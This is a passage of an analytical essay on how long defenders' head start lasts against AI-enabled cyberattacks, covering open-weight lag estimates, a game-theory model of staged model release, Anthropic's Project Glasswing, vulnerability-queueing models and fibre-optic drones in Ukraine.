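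A forecast can be useful even if its timing is wrong. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices, so defenders may have had more time than OpenAI's warning suggested. Stockpiled protective equipment would still be useful if the danger came later than expected.

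Many of the preparations Toner suggests do not require AI. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, plan how to recover from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare vaccines. Developers could also build the newest models into widely used security software before attackers have equivalents. She offers these as sketches, since she is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

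She also admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Operators of critical infrastructure may be very hard to reform. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she would not expect society to cope well.

### The dispute over nonproliferation

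Toner is responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues for keeping dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely. Their strategy is to track advanced chips, protect the parameters of dangerous models from theft, and build in safeguards that make models less useful for attacks.

The case for this strategy starts from the premise that AI may soon make it much easier to release a new pathogen or disable critical infrastructure. Some people would try, existing defences could not reliably stop them, and a single success might kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts all of this but does not conclude that only strict nonproliferation can manage the risk.

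Toner objects that the controls would have to reach more people every year. She compares this to an imaginary world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, but Toner says that AI often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a gaming chip within a couple of years. She sees more promise in chip controls that limit who can build the largest clusters, because training the newest models will still need scarce hardware.

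Some threats may have no adequate defence, in which case a buffer only postpones the harm. Toner does not show that every dangerous capability has a defence. But nonproliferation may also only delay the harm from such threats, because the falling cost undermines permanent denial.

The two sides are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation mean only a delay of a year or two, often because they worry more about AI systems escaping human control than about terrorists. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, seem to want to deny access indefinitely.

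Bernardi and colleagues describe in more detail what society could do during a delay. They follow a harmful use of AI through five stages and give a type of intervention for each. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake e-mails to a company's staff, hoping to steal its secrets.

| Stage | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Changing the capability | A developer avoids creating a dangerous ability |
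| Diffusion | Changing the capability | A developer releases the model to more people in stages |
| Use | Avoidance | The company makes its staff's contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | Defence | The company trains staff to recognise fake e-mails |
| Further impact | Remedy | The company keeps false documents on its servers, so a thief cannot trust what they steal |

The last three are forms of *adaptation*, which reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread. Adapting means assessing the risks, choosing and carrying out responses, measuring whether they work, and repeating this as AI changes. The buffer has to be long enough for at least one such cycle. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

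### How long the buffer lasts

The release of an equivalent open-weight model is a convenient end date for the buffer, because anyone can then download the model and run it without supervision. Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers control access.

| Capability measured | Source of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General, since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
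| Cyber, through most of 2025 | AISI, July 2026 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figure comes from an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. An earlier Epoch AI estimate on the same index was three months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* contains the British institute's figures. The institute warned that the narrower gap gave defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

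Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figure for the lag in cyber capability, six to seven months. This is the best current estimate of the cyber buffer, but it does not show that the buffer has grown since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests on different models.

All these estimates of the lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An average lag can also be misleading after an unusually large advance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers compared models on offensive cyber tasks. They found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. However, attackers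 do not always have to wait for an open-weight model, since some steal access to closed ones.

### Why a long buffer can fail slow organisations

A buffer of four months, or about 122 days, is nearly three times the median of 43 days that Verizon reports for fully patching an exploited flaw. But defenders must first find the flaw and write the patch. Researchers who report a flaw commonly give the software maker up to 90 days to prepare a fix before they publish the details. If the maker uses all 90, a four-month buffer leaves 32 days to install the fix.

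Suppose that every 43 days, half of the organisations that are still exposed finish patching. The table shows how many would still be exposed when the buffer ends.

| Length of buffer | Still exposed if the patch is ready on day 0 | Still exposed if the patch is ready on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14% | 60% |
| 6.5 months | 4% | 18% |

These figures are optimistic, because patching slows down over time and organisations never fully fix some flaws. The organisations still exposed to one flaw are also likely to be late in patching the next. A seven-month buffer would have been too short for the Cisco flaw that took a median of 232 days to patch, even if the patch had been ready on the first day.

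Doubling the buffer would therefore help the slowest organisations less than shortening the steps that delay them. A maker that finished the patch in 30 days instead of 90 would give its customers two more months to install it, and a cloud service could install it for them.

### A model of when to release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long a laboratory should give defenders exclusive access to a new model. The laboratory first chooses whether to release the model to an attacker and a defender at the same time, give it to the defender some weeks earlier, or withhold it from both. The attacker and defender then respond. The game lasts 48 one-week rounds and involves up to three software flaws.

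In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and users then install it gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use it every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can instead use the patch to work out an exploit. Releasing a tested patch always works, and the chance of success for every other attempt depends on that side's AI model. An exploited flaw does one unit of harm a week if nobody has the patch, and proportionally less as more users install it.

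If a step has a one in four chance of success each week, it takes four weeks on average. Adding up the average times for each side's steps gives the expected time for that side to finish. The next table shows these totals for a single flaw, using the paper's chances of success and leaving out the attacker's option of working from the patch.

| Access to AI | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender releases a patch after |
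|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If neither side has Mythos Preview, the attacker leads by about 1.5 weeks. Giving it to both sides makes both faster but widens the attacker's lead to about 3.1 weeks, because the model improves exploit writing more than patching and the defender has more steps to complete. If only the defender has it, the defender finishes about 1.5 weeks ahead.

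The defender can finish first despite having more steps to complete. With the paper's figures for GPT-4o, a much older model, the defender would release a patch after about 35 weeks, while the attacker would need 39 to write an exploit. The conclusion that equal access favours the attacker therefore depends on the estimated chances of success as well as the number of steps.

In the full game, giving both sides better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. Defenders' welfare, which counts the harm they suffer and the cost of their actions as losses, changed little, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two sides' capabilities matters more than the level they share.

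They also assume that each week of delay costs the laboratory something, for example in lost sales. If $u(W)$ is defenders' welfare when the attacker has to wait $W$ weeks, and $c$ is the weekly cost of delay, the laboratory chooses $W$ to maximise

$$u(W) - cW$$

The laboratory should extend the delay only while the further gain in welfare exceeds the further cost. At the chosen cost of 0.05 units a week, the best delay for two flaws is 24 weeks, which raises welfare by 3.48 units at a cost of 1.2, for a net gain of 2.28. Keeping the attacker on the older model for all 48 weeks appears to raise welfare by about 3.75 units at a cost of 2.4, for a net gain of only 1.35. The second 24 weeks therefore add very little protection for the same cost as the first 24. A higher weekly cost shortens the best delay.

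The figure of 168 days is much less certain than the general pattern. Landolt and colleagues could not measure the cost of delay, so they tried many values and chose one at which the laboratory faced a real trade-off. With one flaw instead of two, the best delay at that cost is 84 days.

Landolt and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate the chances of success from published test results, rather than measuring them. The five "experts" on the panel were all GPT-5.1 playing different roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. When the researchers varied the estimates by the amount the experts disagreed, giving defenders early access was still best in 80–95% of cases. But five copies of one model may share the same mistakes, which this check would miss.

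The game also assumes full observability: each side can see the other's exact progress on every flaw. Real defenders seldom know this. Landolt and colleagues accept that the assumption makes the defender too strong, but argue that early access would still help without full observability.

The assumption about patching is also optimistic. The average repair time in industry data is 63 days, but the model assumes that coverage grows steadily until everyone has the patch after 63 days. The average user in the model therefore waits only about half as long as the data suggest, and nobody takes six months. The model can show why a head start helps, but it can't be used to estimate how many slow organisations one would protect.

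### Project Glasswing

The best evidence on a real head start comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which studies the effects of Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The partners could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software, and many had already been using it for several weeks.

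Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June. Independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws did not get access, nor did any firm controlled from China or Russia.

Mosk compared disclosures by the twelve partners and IBM with those by 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. Chinese firms are a useful comparison because none could join later. Mosk measured how much more the partners' disclosures grew in percentage terms, assuming that both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate. A second comparison, with 26 large firms from outside China, ends in May 2026 because some of those firms may have joined in June.

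| Outcome for firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with other large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, not significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points, not significant | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Number exploited within three months | Not estimated | No significant change |

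Disclosures more than doubled compared with Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month. The programme included only 13 firms, so the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 240%. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier number, so the extra disclosures were not mostly trivial.

The rise compared with other large firms may be smaller partly because it covers a shorter period, only April and May. The partners' lead over Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months of access, at roughly 27% and 68%, and the much larger increases came later.

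Part of the 120% increase may be due to other Anthropic models, which Chinese firms also could not use. Anthropic had released one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. That figure may be too low, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

Mosk also checked whether firms were publishing old findings. The typical time between reserving an identification number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the discoveries were new. The firms' own teams published about 32 flaws per firm each month after the launch, compared with 4 before. Mosk found no effect when testing a fake launch date a year earlier, and no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules.

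The extra discoveries did not noticeably slow patching of the flaws that firms disclosed. But Anthropic reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Access led to an estimated 470 or so extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months. The firms' actual disclosures rose by about 1,100 a month, and at that rate it would take nine months. Both periods are longer than the current estimate of the buffer, though the 10,000 may include flaws found by organisations outside the 13 firms.

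### What happened to attacks

Attackers exploited a smaller share of the disclosed flaws after the launch, but not necessarily fewer flaws. If disclosures rise by 120% and the number exploited stays the same, the share exploited falls from 1.4% to about 0.64%, which accounts for nearly 0.8 percentage points of the 0.9-point fall.

Mosk found no change in the number of flaws exploited compared with other large firms. Both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. These numbers are small, so the data fit anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. Mosk treats the fall in the share exploited as only suggestive.

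The result is still somewhat reassuring, because publishing so many flaws could have helped attackers. Compared with other large firms, public exploit code for the partners' flaws rose roughly in line with disclosures, but known attacks did not. Attackers may have had limited time and chosen only the most profitable flaws.

There is no evidence yet that Glasswing prevented attacks. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers, the number of zero-days in partners' products should eventually fall, but it did not fall in the period Mosk studied. Attackers had probably developed many of those exploits before Glasswing launched, so a benefit could still appear later.

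The most important limit is that Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches. A partner can find a flaw, fix it and publish the patch within a month while thousands of customers remain vulnerable. Those customers may be at greater risk for a time, because the patch helps attackers locate the flaw. More patches may also overload organisations that already struggle to keep up, although makers often combine many fixes in one update.

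The data count each exploited flaw once, even if attackers use it against hundreds of organisations, as they did in the PaperCut campaign. The number of exploited flaws could therefore stay the same while the number of victims grew. Mosk also counts only exploitation within three months of disclosure, so the count may miss later attacks on the slowest organisations. Neither limit reverses the finding about discovery, but because of them the data cannot establish whether users became safer.

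### Objections to early access

#### Excluded firms and countries

Early access can widen the gap between firms that have it and those that do not. Chinese firms make many of the routers and cameras that attackers exploit, and criminals use networks of infected devices on a large scale. A flaw in an excluded firm's product can therefore endanger people who never bought it.

Some of the benefit may reach other firms indirectly. Mosk followed outside researchers who had previously worked only on partners' software. After the launch, they reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese vendors. They seem to have moved to products where they faced less competition from AI, but their reports on partners' software may already have been declining before the launch. A few researchers changing targets also cannot replace giving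 a whole country's firms access to the model.

#### Leaks

Giving a model to more defenders increases the risk that it leaks. Bernardi and colleagues cite Meta's Llama, whose parameters appeared online a week after Meta began giving them to researchers on request. If, for illustration, each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with twelve organisations and 87% with 200.

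Keeping the parameters on the developer's own servers reduces this risk, because users can send requests without receiving a copy. The developer can also monitor requests and end a customer's access. Someone could still steal a login, but that is easier to reverse than a leak of the parameters, which people can copy indefinitely.

#### Rival developers

A laboratory can delay its own model but not its competitors' models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after the launch of Glasswing. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI concluded that the recent progress was not limited to one family of models.

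The partners still had an advantage after GPT-5.5 was released. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working exploits, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. OpenAI also restricted risky cyber uses in the public version. The best Chinese open-weight model in the same comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4. Early access can remain useful after a rival releases a good model, but *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out this competition. If a rival released an equally capable model without restrictions after eight weeks, a planned 24-week delay would protect defenders for only eight weeks.

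#### Independent rediscovery

Attackers may find the same flaws before the patches are ready. This used to be rare for browser flaws, but Landolt and colleagues argue that AI makes independent discovery much easier. If they are right, the thousands of undisclosed flaws that Glasswing partners have found would become more dangerous the longer they stay unpatched.

Rediscovery is also why early patches are useful, since fixing a flaw that no attacker would ever find protects nobody. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders find and fix 800 during the buffer, and attackers later find 100 of the original 1,000 with a similar model. If the two searches are independent, about 20 of the attackers' 100 will still be open. If the similar models lead both sides to the same flaws, none may be open. A strong tendency to find the same flaws therefore helps defenders if they finish patching in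 time, but helps attackers if the patches are late.

### Choosing which defenders get access

*Differential access* means deciding who can use a capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. A developer could make a low-risk cyber tool available to everyone and encourage defenders to adopt it. For a more dangerous tool, the developer could check users' identities and monitor what they do. It could restrict the most dangerous tools to a few organisations, or keep them in-house and use them on defenders' behalf. The right choice depends on how much harm the tool could do, how securely a defender could use it and how many other people that defender protects.

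Vetting individual researchers would partly address the objection about exclusion. Independent researchers find many flaws in open-source software, and a developer could let approved researchers use features it blocks for the public. Access could depend on a verified identity and a record of each request. This would cost more to administer than giving access to a dozen large companies, and it would still exclude people in countries where the developer does not offer its services.

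A small group of major software makers and security companies could instead use the model to fix widely used products quickly. Each member protects many customers, so even a small group can provide wide protection, with few opportunities for a leak. Glasswing's original partners fit this description. But this approach works poorly for equipment that customers have to patch themselves and for software that an organisation wrote for its own use.

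Developers or governments could also pay companies to build protective tools for hospitals, water utilities and other organisations that cannot use a frontier model safely. The companies would get early access to the model, and their customers would get a simpler product. This would help only if the companies started early, because building, testing and selling a product could take longer than a six-month buffer.

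For the most dangerous models, a developer or government could offer testing as a service. Its staff would use the model to attack an organisation's systems, with permission, and report the weaknesses they found. The organisation would not need its own AI experts, and it would never have access to the model, which limits the risk of the model leaking. The service could find a weakness in a water company's network within days, but the company would still need staff and a maintenance period to repair it.

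## What happens when new windows open before old ones close

A head start helps defenders against one new capability, but the next may arrive before they have dealt with the first, as GPT-5.5 did soon after Project Glasswing began. If advances keep arriving faster than defenders adapt, at least one window is always open, even though each is temporary. The contest then never reaches its long-run balance, because at least one side is always still adapting.

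### How often no window is open

Suppose that windows open independently at an average rate of $r$ a year, and that each lasts $W$ years on average. A window that opened $s$ years ago is still open only if its length $L$ is more than $s$. Adding up the windows that opened at every past moment and are still open gives an average of

$$\int_0^\infty r\,\Pr(L > s)\,ds = rW$$

The integral of $\Pr(L > s)$ is the average length, $W$. Because the windows are independent, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. Its mean is $rW$, so the chance that no window is open is $e^{-rW}$.

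| Three windows a year, each lasting on average | Average number open | None open | Two or more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 37% of the time | 26% |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 61% | 9% |
| 13 days | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5% |

Temporary advantages can thus cause harm indefinitely. If each window leads to 100 units of harm and three open each year, the total is 300 units a year, however good the defence is after each window closes.

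For software, $r$ can be large. Google counted about 17.6 newly exploited flaws a month in early 2026. If one in twenty of these affected an organisation, and it took 43 days on average to patch each one, it would have none left unpatched about 29% of the time. If half of them affected it, it would practically always have at least one unpatched. These figures measure how often attackers would have an opportunity, but not how much harm they would do.

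The formula applies when $r$ and $W$ stay constant long enough for the number of open windows to reach a steady state, windows open independently, and having several open does not make any of them last longer. Only the average length matters, so some windows can last a day and others a year.

Correlated advances can leave defenders exposed less often but to more windows at once. Suppose that, on average, one new AI model a year opens three windows at once, each lasting exactly four months. The average number open is still one, but there are no open windows 72% of the time, compared with 37% when windows open independently. Whenever any window is open, though, at least three are, and an attacker may be able to combine them.

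Windows also last longer when a single team repairs flaws one at a time, because each new flaw has to wait for those ahead of it. With three flaws a year and an average of two months' work on each, the average window lasts four months instead of two, assuming that repair times follow an exponential distribution. If each flaw takes an average of four months, repairs fill all of the team's time. The team then has no spare time to catch up after an unlucky run of flaws, so the backlog tends to grow without limit.

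### What real backlogs look like

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a backlog over time from 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. On average, 219.9 flaws were open at once. If the number open had followed a Poisson distribution, its variance would have equalled its mean, and it would have stayed between about 190 and 250 nearly all the time. The actual variance was 30,930, about 140 times the mean, giving a standard deviation of about 176 flaws.

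Repair times were also heavy-tailed, so very long delays were fairly common. Yun and colleagues prove that if the tail is heavy enough, the backlog changes slowly, so a bad period still affects it much later. But long repairs cannot explain the large variance, because when windows are independent the count is Poisson whatever the mix of repair times. The extra variance has to come from bursts of discoveries, changing conditions or limited repair capacity. The simple formula therefore helps show how $r$ and $W$ interact, but an organisation that used it to plan staffing would be badly unprepared for the worst months.

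*Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026), a companion paper, tests whether a model with limited repair capacity describes a real organisation. It uses only the opening and closing dates of security tickets from a large logistics company to estimate how many people were working on them. In three successive periods, the estimated number of staff was within about 8%, 1% and 3% of the company's records. The estimated number of tickets closed per day was within 10% in the two longer periods but about 39% too high in the short one between them. The model thus seems to describe stable periods well and transitions poorly, which is a weakness if AI is about to cause a transition.

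Better detection can lengthen the queue of open tickets. At the same company, the number had stayed near 100 for years, then rose towards 500 in 2025, which Etcibasi and colleagues attribute to new, highly sensitive detection tools. Many of those tickets were alerts rather than vulnerabilities, but staff still had to deal with them.

Harm can also rise when both sides speed up equally. In a numerical example, Yun and colleagues quadrupled the rates at which flaws arrive, are exploited and are repaired. The typical backlog stayed the same, but successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. A company that tracked only its backlog would not notice this increase.

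### When discovery fills the repair queue

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws in computer systems far more than their repair. Faghani (2026) models the effect in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*. In the model, each system has a pool of undiscovered flaws, and developers add to it as they change the code. Discovered flaws move from the pool into a repair queue, and staff can repair only a limited number per month. The queue stays bounded if, over the long run, flaws that need action arrive more slowly than staff can repair them.

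Faster discovery can break this condition for years, but not permanently. Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws and developers add 10 a month. Researchers find 1% of the pool each month, which is also 10, and staff can repair 20. AI then raises discovery to 10% of the pool a month, or 100 flaws a month at first. The queue of flaws awaiting repair peaks at about 580 after 22 months and takes about seven and a half years to clear. By then, discoveries have fallen back to 10 a month, because in the long run nobody can find more flaws than developers introduce. If staff could repair 40 a month, the queue would peak at about 270 and clear in a little over two years.

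In this example, the total number of flaws, known and unknown, falls by 10 a month from the start because staff who used to have spare time are now fully occupied. A growing queue therefore does not always mean growing danger. The queue is dangerous if attackers can find the same flaws with similar tools, or if the developer publishes patches that users are slow to install.

Faghani adds two ways a long backlog of unrepaired flaws can make each flaw more dangerous. Overloaded staff become worse at judging which flaws are urgent, and an intruder who has taken over one system can spread more easily to others that have unrepaired flaws. For a fixed backlog, Faghani proves that there is a threshold, as in an epidemic. An intrusion dies out if defenders isolate compromised systems faster than it spreads through the links between systems, and otherwise it grows. With a longer backlog, an intrusion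 needs less linking between systems to grow.

The paper's advice is weaker. According to its abstract, *segmentation* (restricting the links between systems) can reduce spread more than faster repair does in networks with a few highly connected hubs. But in the reported simulation of such a network, doubling repair capacity gave a lower risk score (0.657) than cutting the strength of the links by 60% (0.828). Doing both gave 0.623. Faghani chose the parameters rather than estimating them from any organisation, so results for a real network could differ in either direction.

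### When attackers gather faster than defenders respond

An old window can also become more dangerous the longer it stays open. In a model by Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, a new flaw is at first unknown to everyone. The defender discovers it after a random delay, and a team patches discovered flaws in order. Meanwhile, attackers arrive at a base rate $\lambda_0$, and each active attacker attracts others at rate $\lambda$. Each attacker exploits the flaw at rate $\theta$ and then leaves. The attackers' net growth rate is $\kappa = \lambda - \theta$, and the expected number active at time $t$ after the flaw's creation is

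$$n(t) = \frac{\lambda_0}{\kappa}\left(e^{\kappa t} - 1\right)$$

Let $\delta$ be the defender's rate of discovery, $\mu$ the rate at which the team can patch and $\gamma$ the rate at which new flaws appear. The *effective patching rate* is $\mu - \gamma$, the capacity left over after keeping up with new flaws. Over long times, the chance that a flaw is still open falls exponentially, at the slower of the two rates $\delta$ and $\mu - \gamma$. The number of attackers grows exponentially at rate $\kappa$. The expected number of exploits depends on the product of the two, so it is finite only if

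$$\kappa < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa < \mu - \gamma$$

If either condition fails, most flaws are still exploited a limited number of times. But the rare flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits per flaw has no limit.

In the paper's baseline, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15 and the discovery rate is 0.25. The team can patch 1 flaw per unit of time while 0.8 arrive, so the effective patching rate is 0.2. The expected number of exploits per flaw is 34. The table shows this case and the paper's example of doubling both sides, with the other values calculated from the paper's formula.

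| Change to the defence | Exploits per flaw | Exploits per flaw if attackers arrive and attract others twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | No limit |
| Discovery twice as fast | 16 | No limit |
| Patching twice as fast | 5.0 | No limit |
| Both twice as fast | 0.9 | No limit |
| Discovery three times and patching twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.1 |

Doubling patching speed helps a great deal at first because it raises the effective patching rate sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2. After that, discovery is the slower step. Even instantaneous patching would only reduce the number of exploits from 5.0 to 4.0, since flaws would stay undiscovered for just as long. Against the faster attackers, no patching speed is enough unless discovery also becomes more than 2.2 times as fast. Cosandal and colleagues prove that if the discovery and patching rates share a fixed budget, the best split makes discovery and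 effective patching equally fast.

Doubling both sides takes the number of exploits per flaw from 34 to no limit, but this result depends on which rates are doubled. Cosandal and colleagues doubled the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, but not $\theta$, the rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves. The attackers' net growth rate therefore more than tripled, from 0.15 to 0.55. If $\theta$ had doubled too, the formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, fewer than the original 34. The assumption that attackers leave after one exploit is also unrealistic, as the PaperCut campaign showed.

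The number of attackers also cannot grow forever. Cosandal and colleagues study another version in which interest in a flaw fades, and the expected number of exploits in that version always stays finite. The sharp threshold is best understood as a warning that harm can rise steeply when the slowest defensive step falls behind, not as a prediction about any real system.

| Work | Proved | Simulated | Fitted to real data |
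|---|---|---|---|
| Cosandal and colleagues | The condition for finite exploits; the best division of effort | Checks that the formulas are right | Nothing |
| Faghani | The threshold for spread with a fixed backlog | Growth of the backlog; the effects of repair and segmentation | Nothing |
| Yun and colleagues | Sufficiently heavy-tailed repair times make backlogs persist | The effect of faster attack and defence | The backlog of 4,410 open-source flaws |
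| Etcibasi and colleagues | Nothing | Backlogs under different staffing levels | The same flaws, and one company's tickets |

Neither dataset records when attackers exploited a flaw. The fitted models therefore describe how defenders' queues behave, and the claims about how AI changes the number of successful attacks remain theoretical.

### Drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides have repeatedly had to adapt to each other. Both use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The early ones relied on radio, so both armies deployed jammers. In spring 2024 Russia started using drones that receive commands through a long optical fibre, so jammers cannot block them. According to CEPA, a think tank, Kyiv did not at first consider fibre-optic drones necessary.

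In bright sunlight, Ukrainian soldiers could see the drones' fibres and follow them back to the Russian operators. Trench Art's *Ukraine Found a Way to Beat Russia's Unjammable Drones* reports that this stopped working once too many fibres from earlier drones covered the busiest battlefields. Ukraine can still shoot the drones down, block them with nets and armour, or attack their crews before launch, as Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* describes. The Atlantic Council also lists acoustic sensors and experimental detection systems that use AI. Jammers remained useful against many other drones, so each side had to maintain its old defences while building new ones.

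Several people have estimated how long such advantages last. In March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave the US Congress figures, which the blog Isegoria (2024) quotes. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reports his estimate for radios. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett and the war correspondent David Kirichenko gave their estimates in a CEPA article.

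| Advantage | Estimated duration |
|---|---|
| Peak effectiveness of a new weapon | About 2 weeks (Patt) |
| Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, before jamming cut its success rate from 70% to 6% | 6 weeks (Patt) |
| A radio before it needs reprogramming or replacement | About 3 months (Patt) |
| One cycle of new drones and defences | 2 weeks to 3 months (Bendett); typically a few months (Kirichenko) |
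| Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones | At least 20 months, from spring 2024 to January 2026 |

The last row is the most informative because Russia's lead lasted through many of the short cycles. Twenty months is long enough for about seven of Bendett's longest cycles. An army can develop a working response within weeks and still need years to produce enough of it. In August 2025, Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had acknowledged that Russia was ahead in both the number and range of these drones. In January 2026 he said that Ukraine was still only "catching up", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026).

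This may also explain why observers disagree about which side adapts faster. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Russia as slower to innovate but able to deploy proven ideas in large numbers. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that tactical leaders consider Russia slightly ahead in tactical adaptation, partly because it spreads successful methods more systematically along the whole front.

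Only the Excalibur estimate rests on a measured success rate, but its timing is disputed. A Washington Post article in the Sun Journal, based on confidential Ukrainian assessments, says the rate fell below 10% "over a period of months", not in six weeks. The Japan Times (2024) confirms that the shells worked well at first and that Ukraine stopped using them, but does not say how quickly they failed. The other short figures are expert judgements. Like the figures for recent software flaws, they may also leave out the longest cases because those have not ended yet.

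### Is there a stable balance to return to?

In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank argues that defenders who rely on traditional tools have "no stable equilibrium to return to". After earlier shocks, such as Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government hacking, institutions could adapt once and recover. Blank expects AI to make attackers' capabilities double every four months, so a response adequate now would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. He still hopes that AI-driven defences will eventually create a new balance.

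If the rate at which windows open doubled every four months, defenders would have to halve the length of each window just as often to stay equally safe. Windows that last four months today would have to close within 15 days a year from now, and within two days a year after that. A county water utility, one of Blank's examples, could not close windows that quickly.

But doubling attackers' capability would not necessarily double the number of windows. Attackers can only use flaws that exist, and, as in Faghani's model, the long-run rate of discovery depends on how fast developers introduce new ones. Blank's argument is therefore strongest for the years when AI is finding the flaws accumulated in old software. For it to hold indefinitely, new flaws or new kinds of attack would have to keep appearing ever faster. That could happen if AI greatly increases the amount of code companies write and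 the code is no safer than before.

Defenders can also reduce $r$ directly, by removing a whole class of flaws instead of patching them one at a time. A memory-safe programming language, such as Rust, prevents ordinary code from reading or writing outside the memory that belongs to it, a protection that would normally have stopped Heartbleed. Many of the flaws that Yun and colleagues studied were also memory errors, in programs written in C and C++.

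The best-known evidence of the effect comes from Google's Android. Google began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. By its own count, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, the total fell by about two thirds. In the example with three windows a year lasting four months each, cutting $r$ by two thirds would raise the time with no window open from 37% to about 72%. Defenders would have to shorten every window from four months to about 40 days to achieve the same by patching faster.

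The change took about five years at Google, which controls its own code and employs many skilled programmers. The company also changed other things in that period, such as its testing, so the new languages may not account for all of the improvement. Memory-safe languages do not prevent stolen passwords, careless configuration or errors in a program's logic. Blank's list of what Mythos Preview found includes logic flaws in cryptographic software as well as memory errors, so attackers would still have other flaws to exploit.

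Safer programming languages also do little for hospitals and water utilities whose old equipment runs software that its makers may never rewrite. Blank expects such organisations to stay unpatched for years. For them, his claim that there is no stable balance could hold long after newer products have reached one.
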